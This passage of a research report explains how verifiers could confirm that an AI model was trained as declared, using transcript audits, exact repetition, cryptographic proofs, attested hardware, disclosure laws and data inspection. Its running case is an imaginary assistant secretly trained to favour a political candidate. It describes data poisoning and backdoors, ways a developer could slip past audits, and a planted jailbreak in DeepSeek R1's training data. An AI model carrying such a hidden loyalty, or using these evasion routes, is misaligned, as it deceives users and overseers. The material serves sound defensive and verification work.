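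A sealed transcript remains useful after the first audit. If a journalist later noticed that the imaginary assistant favoured one candidate, the verifier could re-run many more segments, perhaps starting with those near the end. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests storing such records securely for later analysis with better methods, which might deter cheating even if the first checks are unreliable. A developer that expects later audits has much more to fear than one that expects a single audit of 2% of its segments.

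### Recording every update

Long gaps between checkpoints leave room for undeclared training. Liu and Sharma's system limits this by recording a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data used. The fingerprint is a hash of a small summary of the weights, and computing it is much faster than saving a full copy. The fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, so a trainer can't easily insert an unrecorded update between them. The system also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the recorded data and procedure produced the recorded change.

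Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their main tests on models split across several chips, it lengthened training by at most 19%. It almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in amounts that earlier research had found large enough for effective poisoning.

In these tests, however, the altered data were spread evenly through the run. If 250 updates each contained one undeclared document, replaying 1% of all updates would have a 92% chance of including at least one of those 250. If a single update contained all the documents, the chance would be 1%. The verifier could raise the odds by replaying more updates, which would take more compute.

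The system also requires trust in a recording program that runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to protect it, and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour or change it without leaving evidence. They designed the system partly for a public leaderboard, where researchers want to prove that they trained their models as they claim. The assumption is riskier when the trainer is a large AI company with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat.

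Records outside the developer's control would help, because the developer would have to make its transcript agree with them. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that could intercept the data passing between chips in a data centre, so that a verifier could compare the traffic with the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a signed hash or copy of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this feature could take one to five years to develop.

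Verifiers must also read the training code. Baker and colleagues warn that a program could claim to train a model but instead copy in finished weights hidden in the data. Re-running it would reproduce the declared result exactly. They suggest requiring developers to divide the code into the standard parts of a training program, so that verifiers can connect the parts themselves and replace some with their own versions.

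### Reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol "does not apply to online or reinforcement learning". The model writes its answers during training, so the developer cannot hash the data in advance. The developer also cannot shuffle the data, because each round depends on the one before. Without a fixed dataset and order, the protocol loses its main defence against a transcript that the developer constructed afterwards.

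This leaves a serious gap, because a verifier could confirm every step of the imaginary assistant's pretraining and learn nothing about post-training, when the assistant came to favour a candidate.

Supervised fine-tuning is easier to verify because the developer usually chooses the examples beforehand. Choi and colleagues allow for training on one dataset after another, with a new seed for each, as long as each dataset is large enough that the developer can't search through all its possible orders. Xia and colleagues tested an audit of fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights. They ran 100 steps and planted three violations: a false report of the loss, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update.

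A separate program then chose ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, which contained the false report about the weights. Targeted checks caught the other two violations. The random audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. When a fine-tuning run is this short, a verifier may prefer to re-run all of it to avoid the uncertainty of sampling.

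However, the settings that make steps repeatable slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by between 13% and 50%, depending on the length of the texts. The experiments trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources. A developer that changed all the weights would have to store far more at each checkpoint.

Reinforcement learning needs a fuller transcript, which would have to include the prompts, the model's answers, the scores, the random choices made in generating the answers, and the hash of any model used as a grader. The verifier could then regenerate some answers, grade them again and repeat the update. The verifier would also need to check the grader, which could bias the model even if every prompt was neutral. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might compensate for the missing random order by checking that the developer did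 not generate the data in a way that helps an attack. They list methods for auditing data, but many are untested for this purpose.

A memory test is also less promising here. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) examines whether an auditor can tell which prompts a developer used to train a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Prompts that the original model already handled well often lead to only small updates, which leave little for an auditor to find.

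Even a complete replay of post-training could miss a loyalty if the data that instilled it is listed openly in the transcript. Xia and colleagues say their system is not meant to catch harmful data that the provider has declared. If the imaginary assistant's developer lists its flattering examples among thousands of ordinary ones, every re-run will match, and somebody will still have to read the examples to find the loyalty.

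## Repeating a whole training run or proving it cryptographically

Repeating training steps exactly removes the noise that can hide an undeclared document from a spot check. But to be sure of every step, someone has to repeat the whole run, or the developer has to prove cryptographically that the run was carried out as declared.

### Why identical runs end in different weights

Computers store the numbers used in training with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Ordinary computers keep many more digits but still calculate (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6.

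Training consists largely of long sums, and different equipment adds them in different orders. As Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain, a graphics chip may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in its own pattern, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. They describe several other causes:

- A chip can calculate a × b + c with one rounding or with two, and compilers choose differently for different chips.
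- Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.
- Different kinds of hardware draw different random numbers from the same seed.
- Standard software hands out the training examples in a different order if the number of chips changes.

The number of chips can also affect the result. Developers split a large model's calculations across many chips, each of which computes part of a sum, so changing the number of chips changes how the numbers are grouped for addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identified this splitting as one of the most important unsolved causes of varying results. The number of requests that a server handles together can also change the order of addition. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking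 Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that this was the main reason why models give varying answers at settings that should remove randomness.

The effects on a model's overall quality are usually small. In the experiments for *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), stable runs with the same seed and settings differed in prediction error by up to about 0.02 nats. In less stable conditions, rounding could determine whether a run stalled. Even a difference in the last digits of the weights changes their hash.

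### What exact repetition changes

If a run is bitwise reproducible, the verifier needs no tolerance and only has to compare two hashes. Suppose the developer of the imaginary assistant slips one extra conversation about its favoured candidate into a batch of thousands. This slightly changes the batch's update. Among billions of weights, some will almost certainly round differently, so a verifier who repeats that step will get a different hash.

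A mismatch proves that the transcript is wrong, but not that anyone cheated. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues point out in *OpGuard* that bugs and hardware glitches can silently corrupt a training run. A developer could blame a faulty chip, and the verifier would have to look at what the mismatch changed. If the developer can't produce inputs that lead to the recorded weights, the verifier should treat that step as unexplained.

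### How far deterministic training has come

AI companies want exact repetition for their own purposes, such as debugging. When a large run goes wrong, the cause may lie weeks back and is hard to find by comparing two runs that also differ by chance. Zhou's team, which includes ByteDance engineers, compares runs bit by bit instead. *DASH* (2026) describes exactly repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, and AMD's guide to its training software, *Determinism and reproducibility*, covers a mode for it.

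The slowdown depends on how much the developer wants to repeat and where. Attention is the part of a model that relates words in a text to one another. *DASH* reports that making attention exactly repeatable can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. Its improved scheduling made the slowest part of that calculation up to 1.28 times as fast.

Deterministic settings generally guarantee the same result only on matching hardware. A verifier would need the same type of chip as the developer, often in the same arrangement, which is a serious obstacle if the original run used 100,000 chips.

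Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed this obstacle for Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They trained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips for about 28 days. Their software computes every sum in a fixed order and gives bit-for-bit identical results on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. One machine can repeat a training step that originally took all 48 chips. It calculates each chip's share in turn, adds the shares within each server, and combines the servers' totals in the same pairs as the original cluster.

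This made training much slower. On 48 chips, ordinary software processed text 5.2 times as fast for a model of the same design. Gensyn also hashed the training state at every step, which widened the gap to 6.7 times by the company's figures. Partly because of this slowdown, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model, and its average score on a set of standard tests was 25.4, compared with OLMo's 31.9.

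A leading AI company is unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown, though some of it comes from software that Gensyn could still improve. The hashing, for instance, takes about six seconds per step on the servers' main processors, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to save nearly all of that time by moving it to the graphics chips. A government could also let the developer use the faster settings and rent matching machines for the audit.

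### Exact repetition in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because developers usually run the model with two different programs, one to generate the answers and one to calculate the updates. Both programs compute how likely the model was to produce each token, and their results often differ slightly because they split the sums differently.

In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement on a model with 30 billion weights. For tokens about which the model was equally uncertain, the typical disagreement was 65% to 96% as large as the change made by one training step. A verifier that tolerated that much disagreement might miss an undeclared step.

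Earlier solutions made both programs add numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers in 1,000 repetitions with a model that has 8 billion weights, but lost about 61.5% of throughput. The team behind SGLang, a program for running models, reduced the loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found that requiring the same order could reduce training throughput by up to 91%, and reported that developers mainly use such systems to debug failed runs.

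Their own system, Unimatch, makes the order irrelevant. Where possible, it divides the work so that each chip calculates complete results, leaving no partial sums to add. Elsewhere, it converts the partial sums to whole numbers before adding them. In the earlier example, counting in tenths turns the sum into 1 + 2 + 3, which is exactly 6 in any order. Training steps took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified programs.

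Unimatch also made training more reliable. Over 300 steps, the model trained with it kept improving, while the unmodified version's score on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2% after training collapsed. Developers may therefore adopt exact methods even if no regulator asks for them.

Zhu and colleagues showed that the two programs agree during a run, which is different from repeating the whole run. vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility* gives settings for repeating reinforcement learning experiments exactly, with an example for a model of half a billion weights. Repeating a leading model's full training run would also require a record of all outside input. For example, if the model searched the web during training, the transcript would have to contain the pages it received, because the web will have changed by the time of the audit.

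### Settling a dispute by repeating one step

Once runs repeat exactly, a regulator with little computing power can rely on other people to repeat them. In refereed delegation, two parties each carry out the whole run and a referee settles any disagreement. Several members of the Open-1B team helped to develop a system of this kind, called Verde, in 2025. A dispute can go like this:

1. Both parties commit to the hash of the weights after every step.
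2. If their final hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
3. If the final hashes differ, the referee compares the hashes from the middle of the run. Matching hashes there mean that the parties diverged in the second half, and different hashes mean that they diverged in the first.
4. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch until only one step remains. Both parties began that step with the same weights and ended it with different ones.
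5. The referee repeats that step and sees who was wrong.

For Open-1B's 80,957 steps, the referee would need at most 17 comparisons, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072, and would then repeat about one eighty-thousandth of the training. Refereed delegation could also expose the developer of the imaginary assistant. A second party that trained only on the declared data would end up with different weights, and the search would identify the first step in which the developer used undeclared examples.

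The procedure requires exact repetition, because random variation between runs would make even two honest parties disagree from the start. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that it also requires at least one honest party. If the same principal controlled both parties, they could agree on a false result and the referee would never check it.

The main cost is the second training run, which few organisations other than governments and rival developers could afford for a leading model. A rival has a strong reason to expose cheating, but a developer would be very reluctant to give it the training data. A government laboratory may be a better choice, unless the model is suspected of being loyal to that government.

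### What outsiders can repeat in open releases

Some developers already publish what an outsider would need to repeat their training. OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI), Apertus (from a group of Swiss universities) and Marin (from an open community project) all come with their weights, data and training recipe. Anyone can search the data for a politician's name, or follow the recipe to train a similar model.

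According to Donaghy and colleagues, however, anyone who follows these recipes will get slightly different weights. In Gensyn's tests, ordinary software processed about 36,000 tokens a second per H100. At that speed, repeating the first 4 trillion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training would take roughly 31,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $93,000 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. This would produce a similar model but would not prove that the published one came from the published data.

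Open-1B is the first of these releases that outsiders can check exactly. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. On the company's figures, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step, or a little over a day for the 100 steps between two checkpoints. About 810 people with one H100 each could therefore repeat the whole run in that time, for about $63,000 in total at the same rental price. People with home computers could also take part, but would need longer.

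The volunteers don't have to trust one another completely. If someone reports a mismatch, anybody else can repeat the same step and see who is right. But if a volunteer falsely reports that a step matched, the mismatch will go unnoticed until someone else repeats the step, so each step needs at least one honest checker.

Gensyn stopped and restarted the run several times and used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched. Its report presents the tools as a way to do outside audits but includes no results from such audits. Gensyn calls its arithmetic library proprietary, so auditors should check whether they can read the source code. If an auditor has to use the developer's closed software, the re-run could reproduce anything hidden in that software.

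The audit covers only pretraining. A developer could publish a fully auditable base model and then fine-tune it in private, so the audit would not apply to the model people use.

### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

Repeating a step requires access to the weights and data, which most companies want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

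The developer commits to the original weights, the added weights, the training examples and the intermediate results. It then proves that in each training step the model processed the examples correctly, and that the developer calculated the changes to the added weights correctly and applied them. The verifier learns only that these claims are true, so the weights, examples and intermediate results stay secret.

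Most of the work in a training step consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the answer is a sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum without adding up all its terms. Suppose the prover claims that four secret numbers, 2, 3, 5 and 7, add up to 17:

1. The prover arranges the numbers in two rows, (2, 3) and (5, 7), and sends the row totals, 5 and 12. The verifier checks that they add up to 17.
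2. The verifier treats the totals as points on a straight line, with 5 at position 0 and 12 at position 1. It picks a random position, say 10, where the line reaches 5 + 10 × 7 = 75.
3. The prover extends each column to position 10 in the same way, which gives 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 and 3 + 10 × 4 = 43. The verifier checks that these add up to 75.
4. The verifier picks another random position, say 4, on the line through 32 and 43, and gets 32 + 4 × 11 = 76. The prover must then show that the numbers it originally committed to also give 76 at those two positions.

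A prover who claimed a total of 18 would have to send at least one false row total and so describe the wrong line. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so the false claim would go undetected only if the verifier happened to pick that point. In real systems, the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁴ points. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of terms, and a sum of a million terms needs about 20.

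An ordinary hash would not work in the last step, so these systems use commitments that the prover can open at any position. For operations such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The prover can also derive the random positions from a hash of its earlier messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

Cryptographic proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't change their sums. But developers normally train with floating-point numbers, which are rounded, so they would first have to convert the training calculation to whole numbers and then serve the weights that the converted version produced.

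### The largest models and the cost

Liao and colleagues proved single fine-tuning steps on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one example per step. Generating each proof took 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, according to Xia and colleagues. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

Training that changes all of a model's weights is harder to prove. Of the earlier systems that Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare in *zkLLMPoT*, Kaizen handled the largest model, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Their own system proves a finished model's score on a text chosen by the auditor, but proves nothing about how the model was trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster LoRA proofs, though according to Xia and colleagues it doesn't give the model's size.

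| System | Model | What each proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | One full training step | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | One full training step | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| zkLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | One LoRA step on one example | 122 to 249 s | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
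| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model, size not given | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 s | 0.008 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion weights | Score on 512 tokens, not training | 41 to 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

If proving a training run took 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, proving a run that used 100,000 chips for 90 days would occupy the same chips for almost 250 years. The true figure would probably be higher, because a full run trains all the weights, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that training only a small added set makes the proof about ten times smaller. Shavit (2023) judged in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that cryptographic methods could not yet handle the largest training runs, and that was still true in late 2026.

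Much of the computation and memory a proof needs comes from the size and quantity of the numbers involved. Training uses 8- or 16-bit numbers, but many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits and have to account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues note that proving one LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the program works through the model layer by layer.

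Proofs of a model's answers have improved faster than proofs of its training. Xia and colleagues cite a company that generated proofs of a 31-billion-weight model's answers at 53 tokens a second on one chip. Training is harder to prove, but the gap may shrink.

Proofs are already practical for a short final stage of fine-tuning. At the speeds *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days, and a laptop could check the combined proof in less than a second. Because the proof covers every step, a developer could not hide an altered step. But the developer could still train the loyalty into the model at an earlier stage that the proof does not cover.

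The system by Liang and colleagues could help an outside auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the text, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. The auditor could compare the model's scores on passages that differ only in the politician's name. But this is still a test of the finished model, and the auditor would have to guess the circumstances in which the loyalty appears. Liang and colleagues also only estimated the proving times, by adding up measurements of separate operations.

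### Training inside attested hardware

Protected hardware can provide a guarantee with much less computation. The developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware signs a record that ties the hashes of the data and code to the hash of the resulting weights. Tan and colleagues say this record should include how the developer sampled from each dataset, the software library versions, the random seeds and the type of chip.

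Training sends much more data between chips than answering questions does, so protection could slow training more. But even if protection halved the speed, training would take a five-hundredth as long as a proof that takes 1,000 times as long as unprotected training.

In exchange, the verifier has to trust the chip maker and the hardware's design, which someone with physical access may be able to defeat. Re-running some of the recorded steps would reduce how much the verifier has to trust them. If the developer had forged the hardware's signature on a false record, re-running an altered step would not produce the recorded weights, but the verifier would have to pick an altered step to discover this.

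Shavit proposed a lighter form of monitoring, in which chips occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory and the developer keeps a transcript that accounts for each copy. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. Shavit designed the system for treaties and national rules, where inspectors may need to know that nobody carried out a forbidden run anywhere, so it also tracks who owns the chips. It can't detect small jobs, such as fine-tuning an existing model on a few unmonitored machines.

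A verifier worried about a hidden loyalty in one service doesn't need to find every training run in the world if users' devices accept only the weights from the recorded run. A model that the developer secretly fine-tuned elsewhere would have a different hash, so the devices would reject it.

### A loyalty in the declared data

Suppose the developer of the imaginary assistant declares training data that includes 500 conversations favouring its candidate. Two rival laboratories can repeat the run and will find nothing to dispute, the zero-knowledge proof will be valid, and the hardware's signature will be genuine. These checks confirm only that the declared inputs produced the weights.

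Auditing can make an auditor certain which documents a model learned from, but the auditor still has to work out what the model learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that auditing makes an auditor "absolutely certain which biases may be present", though they acknowledge that it does not remove those biases. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents from public collections, and Gensyn mostly relied on the filters that the collections' creators had already applied. If 250 of the documents were poisoned, that would be about one in 1.3 million.

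A developer may not know about loyalties trained into its own model. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main way to compromise a model. They describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that became part of the training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The text later allowed users to get past the model's safety rules. An honest developer would have declared those repositories as a source, and every re-run would have matched the original. Exact repetition would expose poisoned data that an insider added without declaring it, but not poisoned data in a declared source.

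Zero-knowledge proofs make this problem worse because they hide the data from the verifier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial remedy called ZKAudit. Once the developer commits to its data and weights, an auditor can ask for a calculation on them and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. The auditor could ask how many documents mention each candidate, for example, but would have to think of the right question without reading the documents.

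Moving the question from the weights to the inputs still helps, because a person can read a conversation and notice that it flatters a politician, which nobody can do with a list of weights. The verifier also knows that the list of inputs is complete, so a careful search can cover everything that went into the training run.

Some of those inputs, however, are models. The LoRA proofs start from an existing model and do not cover how its developer trained it. In post-training, one model may write the examples and another may grade the answers, and either could pass on its own loyalty. To rule that out, the verifier would also need the training records of those models and those of any models used to make them.

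## Disclosing and inspecting what went into training

Even after a verifier confirms that the declared inputs produced the weights, someone has to examine those inputs for anything that would train in a loyalty. The public can't do this, because it is legally entitled only to general summaries. An inspector with full access could probably spot data that trains in a crude loyalty. But experiments since 2025 have shown that a model can pick up a preference from text that looks harmless.

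### What can carry a loyalty into the weights

At least seven kinds of input can do this:

- Pretraining text comes mostly from the public web, so outsiders can add to it.
- Fine-tuning examples often come from contractors, whose staff could tamper with them.
- Preference data record which of several answers people liked best. They can include users' thumbs-up ratings, so, as Banerjee and Aarne warn, outsiders could gradually shift a model's behaviour without breaking into the company.
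- Graders include reward models, which developers train on preference data.
- Reinforcement-learning environments are the tasks on which a model practises, together with the programs that decide whether it has succeeded.
- Text written by other models, known as synthetic data, can carry over the habits of the model that wrote it.
- The specification as actually used may differ from the published one. A private copy with one extra sentence could affect every example that a model writes or grades with it.

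A search of the training examples may miss a biased grader, because the grader can bias the model even if every question is neutral. An inspector can test the grader directly by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in the candidate's name. A fair grader would pick each name about half the time. If the imaginary assistant's grader picks the favoured name 55% of the time, a test with about 780 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting the bias. The test would miss a bias that depends on some detail the inspector left out, such as the voter's district.

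Models that write training data can also pass on a loyalty, and they are even harder to assess because each may be as complex as the model under inspection. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes how a secretly loyal model could tamper with the development of later models once AI does almost all AI research.

### What California and the EU make public

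California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post summaries of their training data on their websites. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, a summary must include the data's general sources and characteristics, their approximate size and how they serve the system's purpose. Developers must also disclose whether they used copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

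These summaries are brief. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on a particular drawing. The summary may name a dataset and a collection period that the illustrator could investigate, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Providers must name the main public datasets, describe private ones more generally, and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content supplied (small companies can list fewer). They must also state whether they used customers' data or synthetic data, and name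 any general-purpose models on the market that produced the synthetic data.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, but California's Attorney General has not ruled out enforcing it, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU rule since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025.

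Either kind of summary could be accurate without revealing a loyalty. If the imaginary assistant's developer trained it on 500 conversations that flatter its candidate, the developer could truthfully describe them as part of a private collection of example conversations. A developer that trained on public code would list the same source site whether or not someone had planted malicious text there, as Pliny the Liberator did before DeepSeek R1 was trained.

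xAI sued to block AB 2013 as the law took effect. In its motion, xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. On March 4, 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard the case on November 18. It had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI.

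xAI also claimed that the law was really aimed at rooting out bias in training data. Bernal rejected this, partly because the law doesn't require developers to disclose anything about bias. Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that disclosure laws are easier to defend when they require facts, such as the sources of the data, than when they require judgements, such as whether the data are biased. A state law requiring a developer to list its datasets would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring it to assess publicly whether the data favour a politician.

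### What an inspector would need

An inspector looking for a loyalty needs the inputs themselves and a record of where each one came from.

| Input | Public summary in California | Public summary in the EU | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | General sources and approximate size | Main datasets and most-used web domains | Every document, with its web address and collection date |
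| Fine-tuning examples and preference data | General description | General description by type of source | Every example and rating, and who supplied or changed it |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Also the names of models on the market that produced it | Which model wrote each text, and access to that model |
| Graders and practice tasks | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | The graders, their instructions, the code and the scores |
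| Specification as used | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | Every version that people or models used in training |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend many of these records. They also want developers to log every filter and change they apply to the data, so that an investigator who later finds poisoned text can work out how it got in. They ask for extra scrutiny of data bought from other companies. An inspector would also need proof that the records are complete, and getting that proof requires the checks on the training run.

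The amount of training text determines how it can be inspected. Banerjee and Aarne assume 100 trillion tokens for a very large model, which would take one person more than half a million years to read without a break, so software has to do most of the work. Post-training data can be small enough for people to read. One person spending two minutes on each conversation could read 60,000 of them in about a year of full-time work, and a team could do it in a few weeks.

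### Public summaries and confidential inspection

Developers have good reasons not to publish all of this. Their choice and mixture of data can be an important advantage over competitors, who could copy it from a full list. AI Law Wiki recounts that Bernal rejected xAI's trade-secret claim because the company had made only general allegations and offered no proof of unique datasets or processes whose value disclosure would destroy. A developer might offer such proof when challenging a law that required it to publish every document.

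A detailed list would also help copyright owners sue. Authors have a legitimate interest in knowing whether their books are on it, but the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a strong reason to keep their summaries vague. Training data can also include customers' conversations and personal details from the web, and publishing these would violate the privacy of people who had no part in the decision.

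Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters secret, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poisoned text that gets past it.

Most of these objections are much weaker if a trusted auditor, bound by confidentiality, examines the data on the developer's premises. The auditor could publish conclusions without publishing the data. Some copyright risk would remain, since a court might order the auditor to hand over notes.

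Public summaries are still useful. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of the brief it filed in support of transparency, the Knight Institute argues that large technology companies control what people can learn about AI systems, and that disclosure laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. In a public summary, a developer also makes factual claims that an auditor or employee can check against the data.

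### How little data is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give the best-known estimate of how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

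Before this study, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens. An inspector who picked documents of similar length at random would have to read nearly two million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250.

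In this experiment, the model learned a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish when a particular phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues also got models to switch from English to German, and used poisoned fine-tuning data to make models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In those experiments too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. But a model does not need to understand anyone's interests to switch languages when it sees a phrase.

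A loyalty that depends on the situation seems to need much more data. Lamerton and Roger used 60,237 conversations to train the models that encouraged a politician's extreme supporters. In the same setup, they needed fewer than 1,000 examples to train a model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence. This comparison is fairer than the one with Souly's 250 documents, because they fine-tuned both behaviours into the same 7-billion-weight model. It suggests that the loyalty took more than 60 times as many examples because it was more complex.

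Neither 250 nor 60,000 is a universal threshold. Lamerton and Roger did not search for the smallest dataset that could produce the loyalty they studied, and a more capable model might learn it from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data could survive clean post-training in models with up to 4 billion weights, and was stronger in the larger ones.

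If a loyalty needs tens of thousands of examples, an inspector has a much better chance of finding it. Lamerton and Roger also mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, and the loyalty still appeared in 56% of test conversations when the poisoned ones made up about 3% of the data. A random sample of 100 conversations from that mixture has a 96% chance of containing at least one poisoned example, though the inspector would still have to recognise it.

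### Why a very accurate filter can fail

Banerjee and Aarne use the figure of 250 poisoned documents to show how accurate a filter for pretraining data would have to be. Those documents contain about 287,000 tokens, at 1,150 tokens each. A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text lets through one poisoned token in 1,000, so an attacker would have to plant 287 million tokens, or about 250,000 documents, for enough to get through. That is only 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. If the filter caught 99%, the attacker would need to plant only a tenth as much.

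Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per document. That raises the attacker's total to 420 million tokens, still a tiny share of the corpus.

In this example, Banerjee and Aarne assume that 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model with 5 trillion weights, nearly 400 times as many as the largest model that Souly and colleagues tested. They estimate the size of the corpus using a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight. They also assume that the filter never removes clean text, which makes the defender's task look easier than it is.

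If the filter wrongly flagged just 0.1% of clean text, it would discard 100 billion clean tokens, and only about one in 350 flagged tokens would be poisoned. An inspector reading the flagged documents would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

The calculation is also too pessimistic because it treats each poisoned document as having a separate chance of getting past the filter. Documents that teach the same behaviour would probably have something in common, so an inspector who recognised a few of the 250,000 could search the whole corpus for similar ones. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, so planting large amounts of text may be feasible, but hiding the pattern would be harder.

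### What screening found in Lamerton and Roger's data

Lamerton and Roger tried screening on three mixtures of poisoned and ordinary conversations. They took 100 random conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each would be as training data, from 1 to 5. They then counted how many of the conversations rated 5 were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Expected poisoned conversations in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
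|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

These counts are so small that, in the mixture with the least poison, the true proportion of poisoned conversations among those rated 5 could be anywhere from 6% to 79%. Still, picking conversations at random would have done much worse.

The screening was better at revealing that the data had been poisoned than at removing the poison. Across the three samples, it gave the top rating to nine of the roughly 22 poisoned conversations they would be expected to contain, so deleting only the top-rated conversations would probably have left more than half the poison in place. But Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, and an investigator who reads it can look for others like it.

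These conversations were also conspicuous because they encouraged political extremism. The imaginary assistant's training data might contain only polite summaries of one candidate's achievements. A reviewer asked to rate how concerning each summary was might give them all a 1. The reviewer would see the favouritism only by comparing them with the summaries of rival candidates.

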